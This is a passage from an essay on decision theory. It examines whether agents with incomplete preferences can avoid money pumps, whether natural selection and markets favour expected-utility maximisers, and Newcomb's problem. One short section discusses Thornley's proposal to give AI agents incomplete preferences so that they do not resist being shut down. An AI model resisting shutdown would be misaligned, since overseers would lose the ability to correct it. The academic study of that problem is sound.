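Another way to avoid the pump is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. Economists call this rule inertia, and *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) attributes it to Truman Bewley. John Wentworth used a similar rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019) to argue that a system with incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation. The collector would keep her egg and lose nothing. But she would also keep it if she could trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. She would miss out on the dollar, which is also a dominated result.

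Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits to more complete ones. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
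| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

They may have to give up their vetoes only some of the time. Suppose that over a hundred evenings, removing John's veto would give them ten more anchovy pizzas and ten fewer mushroom ones. Removing David's veto would change twenty anchovy pizzas to pepperoni, which would leave David worse off. So they agree that John will never use his veto, and that a coin toss will decide whether David may use his. On average (ignoring any interaction between the two changes), they have ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom ones and the same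 number of anchovy ones, and both are better off.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent can gain by adding preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. It can randomise which preferences it adds so that it gets the third option as often as before, the better of the other two more often, and the worse less often. Only a utility maximiser has nothing to gain from such a change, so they expect incomplete preferences to be unstable.

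The argument is presented as a sketch with several acknowledged problems. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no agreement that suits both of them. They also think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in order to exchange it for a better one.

Thornley's reply to *Why Not Subagents?* concentrates on this inconsistency. He suggests that agents with gaps follow what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. If John and David know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule forbids them to keep the mushroom pizza, so they get the improvement without an agreement.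 If they can't foresee the trades, they don't know that they are missing anything and have no reason to make an agreement.

This doesn't cover the case in which somebody else looks ahead for them. Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer, or a process such as evolution, might adjust the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that this could favour completing them, but only if some opportunities are more common than others. Suppose that in half of all cases an agent that picks A misses the chance of an improved A, and in the other half an agent that picks B misses the chance of an improved B. If it picks A with probability *p*, the probability of a dominated result is

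$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever *p* is. A fixed preference therefore doesn't help. If the first kind of case has a probability of 0.6, always picking B reduces the probability of a dominated result to 0.4, but an agent that looked ahead could avoid such results completely.

The answer matters for Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which is to train artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful without resisting attempts to turn them off. If such agents had a reason to close the gaps in their preferences, those preferences might not stay incomplete.

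### Does the policy complete the preferences?

Thornley's policy makes an agent's past choices restrict its later ones. After the collector gives up the album for the egg, she must act as if she preferred the egg to a slightly damaged album. Some critics argue that she is only completing her preferences slowly. If she turns down enough different things, we could eventually describe all her choices with a single utility function, and a decision theorist who studies only behaviour could not distinguish her from an agent that had complete preferences from the start.

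Thornley agrees that a sufficiently wide variety of past choices would have this effect, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. He also argues that an observer who ignores what the agent cares about can't use the coherence argument. If someone keeps paying to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, she is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but perhaps not if she enjoys the sequence of trades. We have to decide which of these she cares about before we can predict that she will stop.

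In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen formally examines whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated results, and whether avoiding them makes its preferences complete. His agent looks at the plans still open to it, rules out those that are worse than others, and picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The agent's preferences can be intransitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as preferred as" includes a strict preference.

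Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether or not it knows what will happen. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He doesn't need this assumption if the agent reasons backwards from its last choice.

On the second question, Petersen distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit from the one it makes. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, as if it had preferred hay all along. But it could equally have walked towards the water. He concludes that when an agent knows its decision tree, following a plan doesn't complete its preferences, because it was free to choose another plan at the start.

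His argument needs more work when options appear that the agent had never considered. For cases without chance events, Petersen proves that no gaps in the agent's preferences close if the later choices contain no new options. If new options appear, the number of options the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how complete its preferences can become, so some sets of options will remain unranked however many choices it makes.

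A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the agent merely completes its preferences all at once, when it picks a plan. This seems right as a description of what happens afterwards. In the discussion of Thornley's post, a commenter had similarly suggested that an agent with gaps acts like one that rolls a die to choose a utility function and then maximises it until the end of the game. Thornley thought that this roughly matched a known theorem. (An agent may also choose a compromise that none of its utility functions ranks highest, which is one reason the match is only rough.)

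The difference appears when the same kind of agent makes many separate choices. Suppose it always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but when choosing between the album and the egg, it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, whether or not the dollar comes with the egg. No single utility function fits these choices, because an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would always take the egg once the dollar was added. An observer who assigns the agent a utility function after watching it once may therefore predict its next choice wrongly.

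### Gaps and uncertain outcomes

Agents with gaps in their preferences face further difficulties when they choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss has placed the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, and somebody adds a dollar to the box on the left. The left box now offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar. But if the collector could look inside, she would have no preference whichever box held the egg, since she can't rank the egg with a dollar against the album or the album with a dollar against the egg. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that she must still prefer the left box, because it gives her better chances of outcomes she prefers.

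*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes how independence conflicts with negative dominance for agents with incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes. Negative dominance is the principle that if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose Alice values each extra apple equally and each extra orange equally, but can't compare apples with oranges. She can have four of each, or toss a coin for ten apples or ten oranges. The coin toss gives her five of each on average, so it is better at every exchange rate. But she doesn't prefer either ten apples or ten oranges to four of each, so preferring the coin toss would violate negative dominance.

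The paper recommends keeping negative dominance and giving up independence. An agent that did this would depart further from expected utility than one with a set of utility functions. Neither paper shows that incomplete preferences lead to dominated results, but someone who gives up completeness still has to say which other axioms to keep.

### Who offers the trades, and what consistency costs

The second premise is that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales concluded that the argument as a whole fails, but that the way it fails helps us model advanced systems. One difficulty is that the two premises concern different sets of situations. The first premise requires only one possible situation in which an agent would lose. But an agent has a practical reason to change only if it is likely to meet such a situation and would lose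 more in it than by changing.

An incoherent agent can lose out even when no one is trying to exploit it. Omohundro's traveller loses money to honest taxi drivers, and Yudkowsky's administrator wastes lives by spending a budget badly. An agent that preferred apples to bananas, bananas to carrots and carrots to apples might walk around a room containing all three until it starved. Gaps in preferences seem much less dangerous than cycles in this respect, because the collector loses only if the right trades appear in the right order and she happens to accept them.

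A hostile environment demands more of an agent, but the threats in it may not be trades. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* points out that a sheep can't refuse to be eaten by a wolf. The sheep needs to be good at escaping, and it isn't clear that complete preferences would help.

Thornley's defence of his policy assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, and he later became less sure that this assumption is reasonable for predicting how advanced agents will behave. But an agent with complete preferences can also end up worse off if it is wrong about its future options. It might turn down A because it expects a chance of something better, and then find that it can only choose between two options worse than A. Changing its preferences wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in its beliefs.

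Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He adds that if a powerful machine goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard for it, we probably won't notice, so it will still look coherent to us. This may be true, but a machine with gaps in its preferences that follows Thornley's policy won't visibly go in circles either. We therefore can't conclude that a machine has a single utility function just because we see no obvious mistakes.

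Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. An agent with complete preferences can forget its history, but it must be able to rank everything it might encounter. Which requirement is easier to meet depends on the agent. An agent that changes its preferences also has to give up something it cares about, which may be worse than an occasional small loss.

Defenders of the coherence argument can retreat to the more modest claim that we could predict nearly everything an advanced agent did by treating it as an expected-utility maximiser. Some of Thornley's critics say nobody meant to claim that every such agent will satisfy the axioms exactly, since a machine might violate them over some trivial matter that never comes up. One commenter adds that for any agent with gaps in its preferences, we can describe an equally capable agent without them, which may well be simpler.

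Thornley replied that an agent can have many gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, so it may behave very differently from an expected-utility maximiser. He agreed that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. But he rejected the claim that a capable agent that starts with gaps will come under pressure from money pumps to close them. Whether we should expect agents without gaps then depends on the process that produces them.

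## Whether natural selection favours expected-utility maximisers

Natural selection could produce agents without cycles or gaps in their preferences. An organism that chooses badly leaves fewer descendants even if nobody tries to exploit it, so an argument from selection doesn't depend on a trader who offers the right swaps in the right order. The argument is also about which organisms we should expect to find, rather than which preferences are rational.

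### Fitness as a number

Gintis (2006), in *Unified Behavioral Science*, gives the simplest version of the argument. In any given situation, the fitness of each action open to an organism is the expected number of offspring it leads to. Suppose an organism is so well adapted that it always takes the fittest action available. If it chooses A over B and B over C, then A is fitter than B and B is fitter than C, so it will also choose A over C. The argument also supports completeness, which the money pumps could not establish, because, of any two fitness values, one is at least as large as the other.

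Expected utility follows almost as quickly. If action *x* yields *j* offspring with probability $p_j(x)$, its expected number of offspring is

$$\psi(x) = \sum_j j\,p_j(x).$$

A gamble that leads to action $x_i$ with probability $q_i$ then has an expected number of offspring equal to $\sum_i q_i\,\psi(x_i)$, which is the expected-utility formula with *ψ* as the utility. This is closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem than to Savage's, because the probabilities are the real chances of each result and the organism need not have any degrees of belief.

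Gintis also cites neuroscientists who find that brains represent the payoffs of different options as neural firing rates and select the option with the highest rate. If that is right, it is more direct evidence for transitive choice, but it is not evidence for expected utility, since Buchak's agent also gives each option a single score.

Sterelny notes in *From fitness to utility* that fitness-maximising and utility-maximising models are formally very similar but maximise different quantities. Animals mostly want things like food and sex rather than descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why with an example. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tried each option once, kept the one that produced more offspring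 and chose at random after a tie would settle on B a third of the time. An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake, because its preference reflects the results of many generations.

An animal can't inherit knowledge of where the food is today. In a model Robson published in 2001, selection fixes the utilities of the possible outcomes, and individuals learn how likely each outcome is. This gives a biological reason for Savage's separation of tastes from beliefs, at least where the value of an outcome is more stable than the chance of getting it.

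Gintis's argument applies only to choices that an organism's ancestors faced often enough for selection to affect them. Savage's axioms also require an agent to rank acts that no one could perform, and failing to rank those has never reduced an animal's reproductive success. Gintis wrote that he knew of no reported failures of expected utility in nonhuman animals. But Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, cites experiments that John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green described in 1995, in which rats violated independence much as people do.

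*The integrative framework for the behavioural sciences has already been discovered* (2007), a commentary on Gintis's work, objects that standard evolutionary theory does not predict that individuals will be maximally rational. Gintis accepts in *Hacia la unidad de las ciencias del comportamiento humano* that preferences are not always consistent, and that we need evidence to find out how widely the model applies.

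### A forager that seems to choose in a cycle

Even a perfectly adapted animal can appear to have cyclic preferences. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer described such foragers in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (2007). A simpler case with invented numbers shows how a cycle can arise.

A small animal has to survive for two days. It can visit one feeding patch a day, and it has enough fat to last one day without food but not two. If it feeds today, it can spend tomorrow safely in its burrow; otherwise it must find food tomorrow or starve. There are three kinds of patch, but only two are ever within reach, and the same two will be there tomorrow.

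| Patch | Chance of escaping predators | Chance of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% |
| B | 85% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 100% |

An animal that has to feed tomorrow will survive with probability 0.2 at A, 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 at B and 0.8 at C, so it will go to the best patch within reach. Its chance of surviving both days therefore depends on which two patches are within reach.

| Patches within reach | Chance of survival if it starts at the safer patch | Chance of survival if it starts at the other | Best start |
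|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.54 | B: 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.425) ≈ 0.61 | B |
| B and C | B: 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.765 | C: 0.80 | C |
| A and C | A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 | C: 0.80 | A |

The animal chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. It can risk A when the alternative is C, because C is a good fallback if the animal is still hungry tomorrow. B is not a good enough fallback, so the animal does not risk A when the alternative is B.

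In 2014, a paper in *Biology Letters* described apparent violations of transitivity, and Gintis replied that they were not real. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he argued that there were more than three options, and that modellers often forget to include the probabilities that options will appear or disappear. For example, "A today with C available tomorrow" is a different option from "A today with B available tomorrow". The animal ranks these two-day plans by its chance of survival, and that ranking is transitive. Gintis and Helbing claim more generally that most observed intransitive choices become transitive once we account for the chooser's state, the time and the social context.

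This is the same defence as redescribing Alice's fish. It works well for the forager, because tomorrow's patches clearly affect its survival and we can identify those patches without watching what the forager chooses. But someone who observes only the forager's visits to patches and assumes transitivity will expect it to choose C over A.

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, uses the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between two senses of rationality to explain why people disagree about such cases. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness, while economists call it rational if it is consistent. The forager's visits to patches are rational in the biologists' sense but not in the economists'. Veit concludes that transitivity is an assumption that suits some models and not others, and that asking whether it is simply true of rational agents is a mistake.

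### Independent and shared luck

Gintis's derivation also assumes that selection favours the highest expected number of offspring. Robson showed in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996) that this depends on whether individuals have good and bad luck separately or together.

Suppose that organisms of some species live for one season and reproduce without mating. A safe way of life yields 2.2 offspring on average. A risky one yields either 1 or 4, with equal probability. Each organism inherits its way of life from its parent.

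If each organism faces the risk independently, as with the chance of meeting a predator, about half the risk-takers in a large population do well each year. Their numbers multiply by (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 per generation, so they outgrow the safe type.

If the risk comes from the weather, every risk-taker has 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. A good year and a bad year together multiply their numbers by 4 × 1 = 4, while the safe type multiplies by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is √(4 × 1) = 2 for the risk-takers and 2.2 for the safe type, so the safe type takes over.

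The *expected* number of risk-takers still grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, but this average depends on a few extremely lucky sequences of years. After 100 years, the risky type is ahead only if at least 57 of them were good, which has a probability of about 10%. Its probability of being ahead approaches zero as more years pass.

Most real risks are partly independent and partly shared. Robson and McNamara covered these cases by letting *r*(*s*) be the average number of offspring that members of a type leave when the environment is in state *s*. The average is over the independent luck of different members in the same year. Selection favours the type with the highest value of

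$$\sum_s p(s)\,\log r(s).$$

Independent luck averages out within each year, but only in a large population. Okasha explains that in a small one, even independent variation puts a type at a slight disadvantage. The effects of shared luck instead multiply from one year to the next, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition.

If all risk is independent across organisms, selection favours the choices that maximise an organism's expected number of offspring. If all risk is shared, it favours the choices that maximise the expected logarithm of that number. If some risk is independent and some is shared, no utility function that depends only on the organism's own number of offspring can, in general, have its expected value maximised by the choices that selection favours.

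Robson's example shows that natural selection can favour individuals that do not maximise expected utility over their own number of offspring. In one gamble, a single coin toss decides whether everybody has 9 offspring or everybody has 1. In the other, each individual tosses its own coin for 8.5 or 1. An individual that cared only about its own offspring would choose the shared coin, since the chances are the same and the better outcome is larger. But the shared coin gives a long-run growth factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation, while separate coins give (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75, so selection favours individuals that choose separate coins, even though that choice looks dominated.

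These choices resemble those in Ellsberg's urn. If the prizes were the same, selection would favour betting on one's own coin whether the winning side was heads or tails. An observer who inferred probabilities from these bets would have to conclude that heads and tails were each more likely on the individual's own coin than on the shared one, which is impossible.

The difference between shared and independent luck depends on how organisms reproduce. Robson and Robalino report an objection that Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes published in 2013. They considered organisms that reproduce continuously, with the same birth and death rates at every age. Suppose shared conditions make such a population grow at a rate of $r_1$ for a time $T_1$ and $r_2$ for a time $T_2$. Its size is then multiplied by

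$$e^{r_1T_1}\,e^{r_2T_2} = e^{r_1T_1+r_2T_2}.$$

The rates add up, so only their average matters, and shared variation in them is no disadvantage. But most animals can't reproduce from the moment they are born. In 2019, Robson and Larry Samuelson showed that shared risk is usually a disadvantage again when birth or death rates depend on age.

### Why a mixture can beat both options

A type can do even better when the weather is shared if only some of its members take the risk. Suppose that each member inherits a tendency to choose the risky option with probability *q*. In a large population, a proportion *q* will take it, so the type multiplies by 2.2 + 1.8*q* in a good year and by 2.2 − 1.2*q* in a bad one. Its long-run growth factor is

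$$\sqrt{(2.2+1.8q)(2.2-1.2q)}.$$

| Proportion taking the risk | Good year | Bad year | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.200 |
| About 31% | 2.75 | 1.83 | 2.245 |
| All | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.000 |

The best proportion is about 31%. The advantage over the safe type is only 2% per generation, but after a hundred generations with equal numbers of good and bad years, the mixed type has grown nearly eight times as much. Biologists call this kind of mixing bet-hedging. It is essential when every option fails completely in some years. A plant whose seeds all germinate at once will die out in the first year that kills every seedling, but one that leaves some seeds dormant can survive.

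No individual that maximises the expected utility of its own offspring strictly prefers to randomise in this way. If *U* is the expected utility of each option, choosing the risky one with probability *q* gives

$$(1-q)\,U(\text{safe}) + q\,U(\text{risky}),$$

which can never be greater than both *U*(safe) and *U*(risky). If the two are equal, the individual is indifferent between all values of *q* and has no reason to choose 31%.

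We can still describe the genotype, meaning all the organisms that share the inherited tendency, as maximising expected utility. The states are good and bad years, an act is a proportion *q*, and a consequence is the factor by which the genotype multiplies that year. The utility is the logarithm of that factor. Sending 31% of the genotype's members to the risky option is a separate act, with consequences of 2.75 and 1.83, rather than a gamble between the other two acts. Its expected utility is 0.809, compared with 0.788 for the safe option and 0.693 for the risky one. So whether expected utility describes the choices depends on whether we treat the organism or the genotype as the agent.

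### What the individual would have to care about

Another approach keeps the individual as the agent. Okasha reports that Philip Curry, drawing on work by Alan Grafen and McNamara, argued in 2001 that selection favours individuals that maximise their expected *relative* number of offspring, which is their own number divided by the population's average that year. An extra descendant matters more in a bad year, when it makes up a larger share of the next generation.

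Suppose that 31% of the population already takes the risk, so that the average is 2.75 in a good year and 1.83 in a bad one.

| Option | Good year | Bad year | Expected relative number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.2/2.75 = 0.80 | 2.2/1.83 = 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Risky | 4/2.75 ≈ 1.45 | 1/1.83 ≈ 0.55 | 1.00 |

When 31% of the population takes the risk, an individual with this utility is indifferent between the two options. It would prefer the risky option if fewer took the risk and the safe one if more did. Individuals that each maximise expected utility would therefore tend to keep the population near the best mixture, without any of them preferring to randomise.

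McNamara had described the same choices as those of an individual that counts only its own offspring but exaggerates the probability of years in which the population as a whole does badly. In this example it acts as if a bad year had probability 0.6. The risky option is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, the same as the safe one. As with the husband who bet on his wife's survival, an observer can't tell from the choices whether the individual has accurate probabilities and cares about its relative number of offspring, or has distorted probabilities and cares only about its own number.

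Okasha thinks that McNamara's version links evolution to the rivals of expected utility. An animal may avoid risky feeding grounds because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, or because selection disfavours variation in the number of offspring itself. Allais similarly distinguished a person for whom money has diminishing value from one who dislikes risk as such. McNamara's formula, like several theories that relax independence, also gives outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities.

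McNamara's weights only partly resemble Buchak's, because his depend on how well everyone else is doing, whereas hers depend on how an outcome ranks among the agent's own possible outcomes. Okasha leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations that people show in experiments.

His answer to the main question depends on what selection can achieve in practice. In theory, it could produce expected-utility maximisers that care about their relative number of offspring. But such an animal would have to track how many offspring all the others had, which is probably impossible for most species. Selection may therefore produce animals that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, with a separate aversion to shared risk. Such animals would violate expected utility. This seems plausible to me, though an animal might also respond to a simpler, usually reliable sign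 of a bad year, such as how scarce food is for its neighbours.

Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino that tested whether people are averse to shared risk. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fired at a random height. She earned money for every box if the laser missed her stack and nothing if it hit. Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone, compared with the 25 that would maximise average earnings. They stacked slightly fewer when the same laser also determined the payments of thirty other people, even when their choice had no effect on those people's stacks. The extra caution disappeared when a subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

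An expected-utility maximiser who cared only about her own payment would have stacked the same number each time. The experiment therefore supports Robson's prediction, but the effect was small, and a group of 31 people in a laboratory differs from a breeding population.

### Cooperation between relatives

Selection can also favour an act that is worse for the individual in every state. Suppose two relatives can each help the other. Helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each individual has one more offspring if it refuses to help, whatever its partner does.

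If relatedness is 1/2, an individual's partner has inherited the same tendency with probability 1/2 and is otherwise like a random member of the population. Let *p* be the proportion of helpers in the population. A helper's partner helps with probability 1/2 + *p*/2, while a non-helper's partner helps with probability *p*/2. The difference in their average number of offspring is

$$\left[3\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac p2\right) - 1\right] - 3\cdot\tfrac p2 = \tfrac12.$$

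Helpers have, on average, half an offspring more than non-helpers, however common they are, so helping spreads. In the 1990s, the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober used correlations of this kind to argue that imagining organisms as rational agents can lead us to predict evolution wrongly. An agent that treated its partner's behaviour as a state, and its own offspring as the consequence, would never help.

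Savage's model works again if we redefine the consequences in terms of inclusive fitness. This measure, introduced by the biologist William Hamilton, adds the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own number of offspring to the effect on a relative's number of offspring, multiplied by the relatedness between the two. If helping leaves the individual with one fewer offspring and gives a relative with relatedness ½ three more, it is worth −1 + ½ × 3 = ½.

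| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Own offspring if it helps | +2 | −1 |
| Own offspring if it doesn't | +3 | 0 |
| Inclusive fitness if it helps | +½ | +½ |
| Inclusive fitness if it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

Helping is now the better act in both states, so an expected-utility maximiser with this utility helps regardless of what it believes about its partner. Okasha makes a similar point about people, who seem to have evolved to care about their relatives. Tracking one's relatives is also much easier than tracking the whole population's offspring. Norms and shared beliefs also affect who helps whom in human groups.

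This solution works only if the effects of helping are additive. Suppose two helpers partly duplicate each other's work, so that when both help, each has 0.8 fewer offspring than if the effects were additive. By the earlier calculation, helpers then have an advantage of 0.1 − 0.4*p*, which falls to zero when they make up a quarter of the population.

In terms of inclusive fitness, helping is still worth 0.5 if the partner doesn't help. If the partner does, the helper has 1.8 fewer offspring and the partner has 2.2 more, so helping is worth −1.8 + ½ × 2.2 = −0.7. When 30% of the population helps, an agent that uses 0.3 as the probability that its partner helps calculates that helping is worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.14, so it helps. But selection is already acting against helpers, since 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.02.

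The solution can also fail when one individual manipulates or coerces its partner. The partner's behaviour then depends on what the individual does, so it can't serve as a state in Savage's table.

### Selection in markets

Market competition resembles natural selection in that traders who lose money have less influence on prices and may eventually disappear. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley examined which traders survive when all save the same share of their wealth.

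Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that traders repeatedly divide all their money between tickets that pay a dollar on heads and tickets that pay a dollar on tails. Ana knows the odds and has logarithmic utility, which leads her to put 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. Ben thinks that the coin is fair and divides his money equally. Whatever the tickets cost, Ana's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. After 60 heads and 40 tails, it has grown by a factor of

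$$1.2^{60}\times 0.8^{40} \approx 7.5.$$

Cora also knows the odds, but she values every dollar equally. If a ticket for heads costs less than 60 cents, she puts everything on heads, and she is ruined the first time the coin lands tails. Ben outlasts her despite his incorrect probabilities, even though she maximises expected utility with correct ones. A trader who always divided his money 60–40 out of habit would do exactly as well as Ana. This kind of market therefore favours a particular way of dividing money, and expected-utility maximisers divide their money that way only if they have the right beliefs and logarithmic utility.

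Blume and Easley reached a different result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), where traders also choose how much to save. The market is complete, meaning traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. If total wealth stays within fixed limits and all the traders are equally patient, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. The model excludes traders like Cora by assuming that everyone will give up almost anything to avoid complete ruin. If traders differ in patience, a patient trader with slightly worse beliefs can drive out an impatient one with better beliefs.

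All the traders in that model maximise expected utility, so the result concerns which beliefs survive. It does not show that expected-utility maximisers drive out traders who choose in some other way. The advantage of accurate beliefs can also disappear in an incomplete market, where people can't insure against every risk. A trader who overestimates the return on his investments may save more than his better-informed rivals and end up with most of the wealth.

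## Choosing among other agents

The traders in Blume and Easley's markets affect one another only through prices, so each can treat the others as part of the state. This works less well when a rival responds to what the agent does, or a friend tries to guess it. Sugden points out that treating other agents as part of the state never strictly fits Savage's theory, which requires us to describe states without mentioning any act. A state description such as "the opponent makes this move" refers to a particular game, and the game includes the agent's own options. Game theorists treat opponents' moves as states anyway, and often cite Savage in support.

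### A rival who copies

Suppose a shopkeeper can charge $10 or $8 for the same article as a rival across the street. With invented numbers, his daily profit is:

| Shopkeeper's price | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $40 |
| $8 | $130 | $70 |

Charging $8 is better in both columns. But if the rival looks at the shopkeeper's window every morning and copies his price, the two prices are always equal. The shopkeeper then gets $100 if he charges $10 and $70 if he charges $8, so he should charge $10.

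The table fails because the act affects which state is true. We can fix it by treating the rival's *rule* as the state, much as Bradley treated the factors behind a person's health as states.

| Shopkeeper's price | Rival copies | Rival always charges $10 | Rival always charges $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $100 | $40 |
| $8 | $70 | $130 | $70 |

Neither price dominates now. If these are the only rules the rival might follow, charging $10 earns the shopkeeper $30 more than the other price if the rival copies and $30 less if he doesn't. A shopkeeper who values every dollar equally should therefore charge $10 if he thinks the rival is more likely than not to copy. He satisfies Savage's axioms just as the cook did, and the only change is that the states are now the rules the rival might follow.

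But the new states are harder to learn about. Suppose the shopkeeper is certain that his rival always charges $8, when in fact the rival copies his price. He charges $8, the rival does too, and each day's evidence fits his mistaken belief. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, which Formenti describes as each player choosing the best response to beliefs that his own observations can't contradict. The shopkeeper loses $30 a day even though he maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule. Formenti studies players who suspect that all their theories about the other players are wrong. These players no longer rely on a single probability, so they depart from Savage in the same way as the cautious agents who bet on Ellsberg's urn.

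### A predictor who moves first

Redrawing the states is less helpful when the other agent predicts instead of responding. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

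| | The closed box has the million | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each state, but the dominance disappears if we draw the states differently.

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

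Savage's requirement that the act should not bear on the state could mean that the act must not affect the state or that it must not be evidence about the state. Each table satisfies only one of these conditions. In the first table, the agent's choice can't change what is in the box, but it is strong evidence about what is there. In the second, the prediction has a 99% chance of being right whatever the agent does, but once the predictor has filled or emptied the box, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right.

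Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) replaces the probability of each state with its probability given that the agent performs the act:

$$V(f)=\sum_s P(s\mid f)\,u(f(s)).$$

If utility equals money, Jeffrey's formula gives taking only the closed box an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It gives taking both boxes 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking only the closed box therefore has the higher expected utility.

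Causal decision theorists, such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, use the probability that a state *would* be true if the agent performed the act:

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(f\Rightarrow s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so the closed box has the same probability *p* of containing the million under either act. Taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

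Both formulas reduce to Savage's when the act neither influences the state nor provides evidence about it. They also give the same result for the rival who copies, since charging $10 both causes him to charge $10 and makes it certain that he will. They differ when an act is evidence about something it doesn't influence.

People who favour the single box observe that those who take it usually leave with a million. People who favour both reply that a friend who could see into the closed box would always advise taking the other one too. They also offer a more ordinary case, in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Jeffrey's formula seems to imply that someone who enjoys smoking should give it up, although that would do nothing for his health. Jeffrey's defenders answer that he already knows he likes cigarettes, so his decision gives him no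 further evidence about the gene. This answer may work for smoking, but it is less convincing when a predictor remains accurate even about people who know their own inclinations.

Imitation raises the same problem. If two people reason alike, each person's choice is evidence of what the other will choose, much as an inherited tendency to help is evidence that a relative will help. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can then have a higher expected utility than defecting under Jeffrey's formula, but never under the causal formula.

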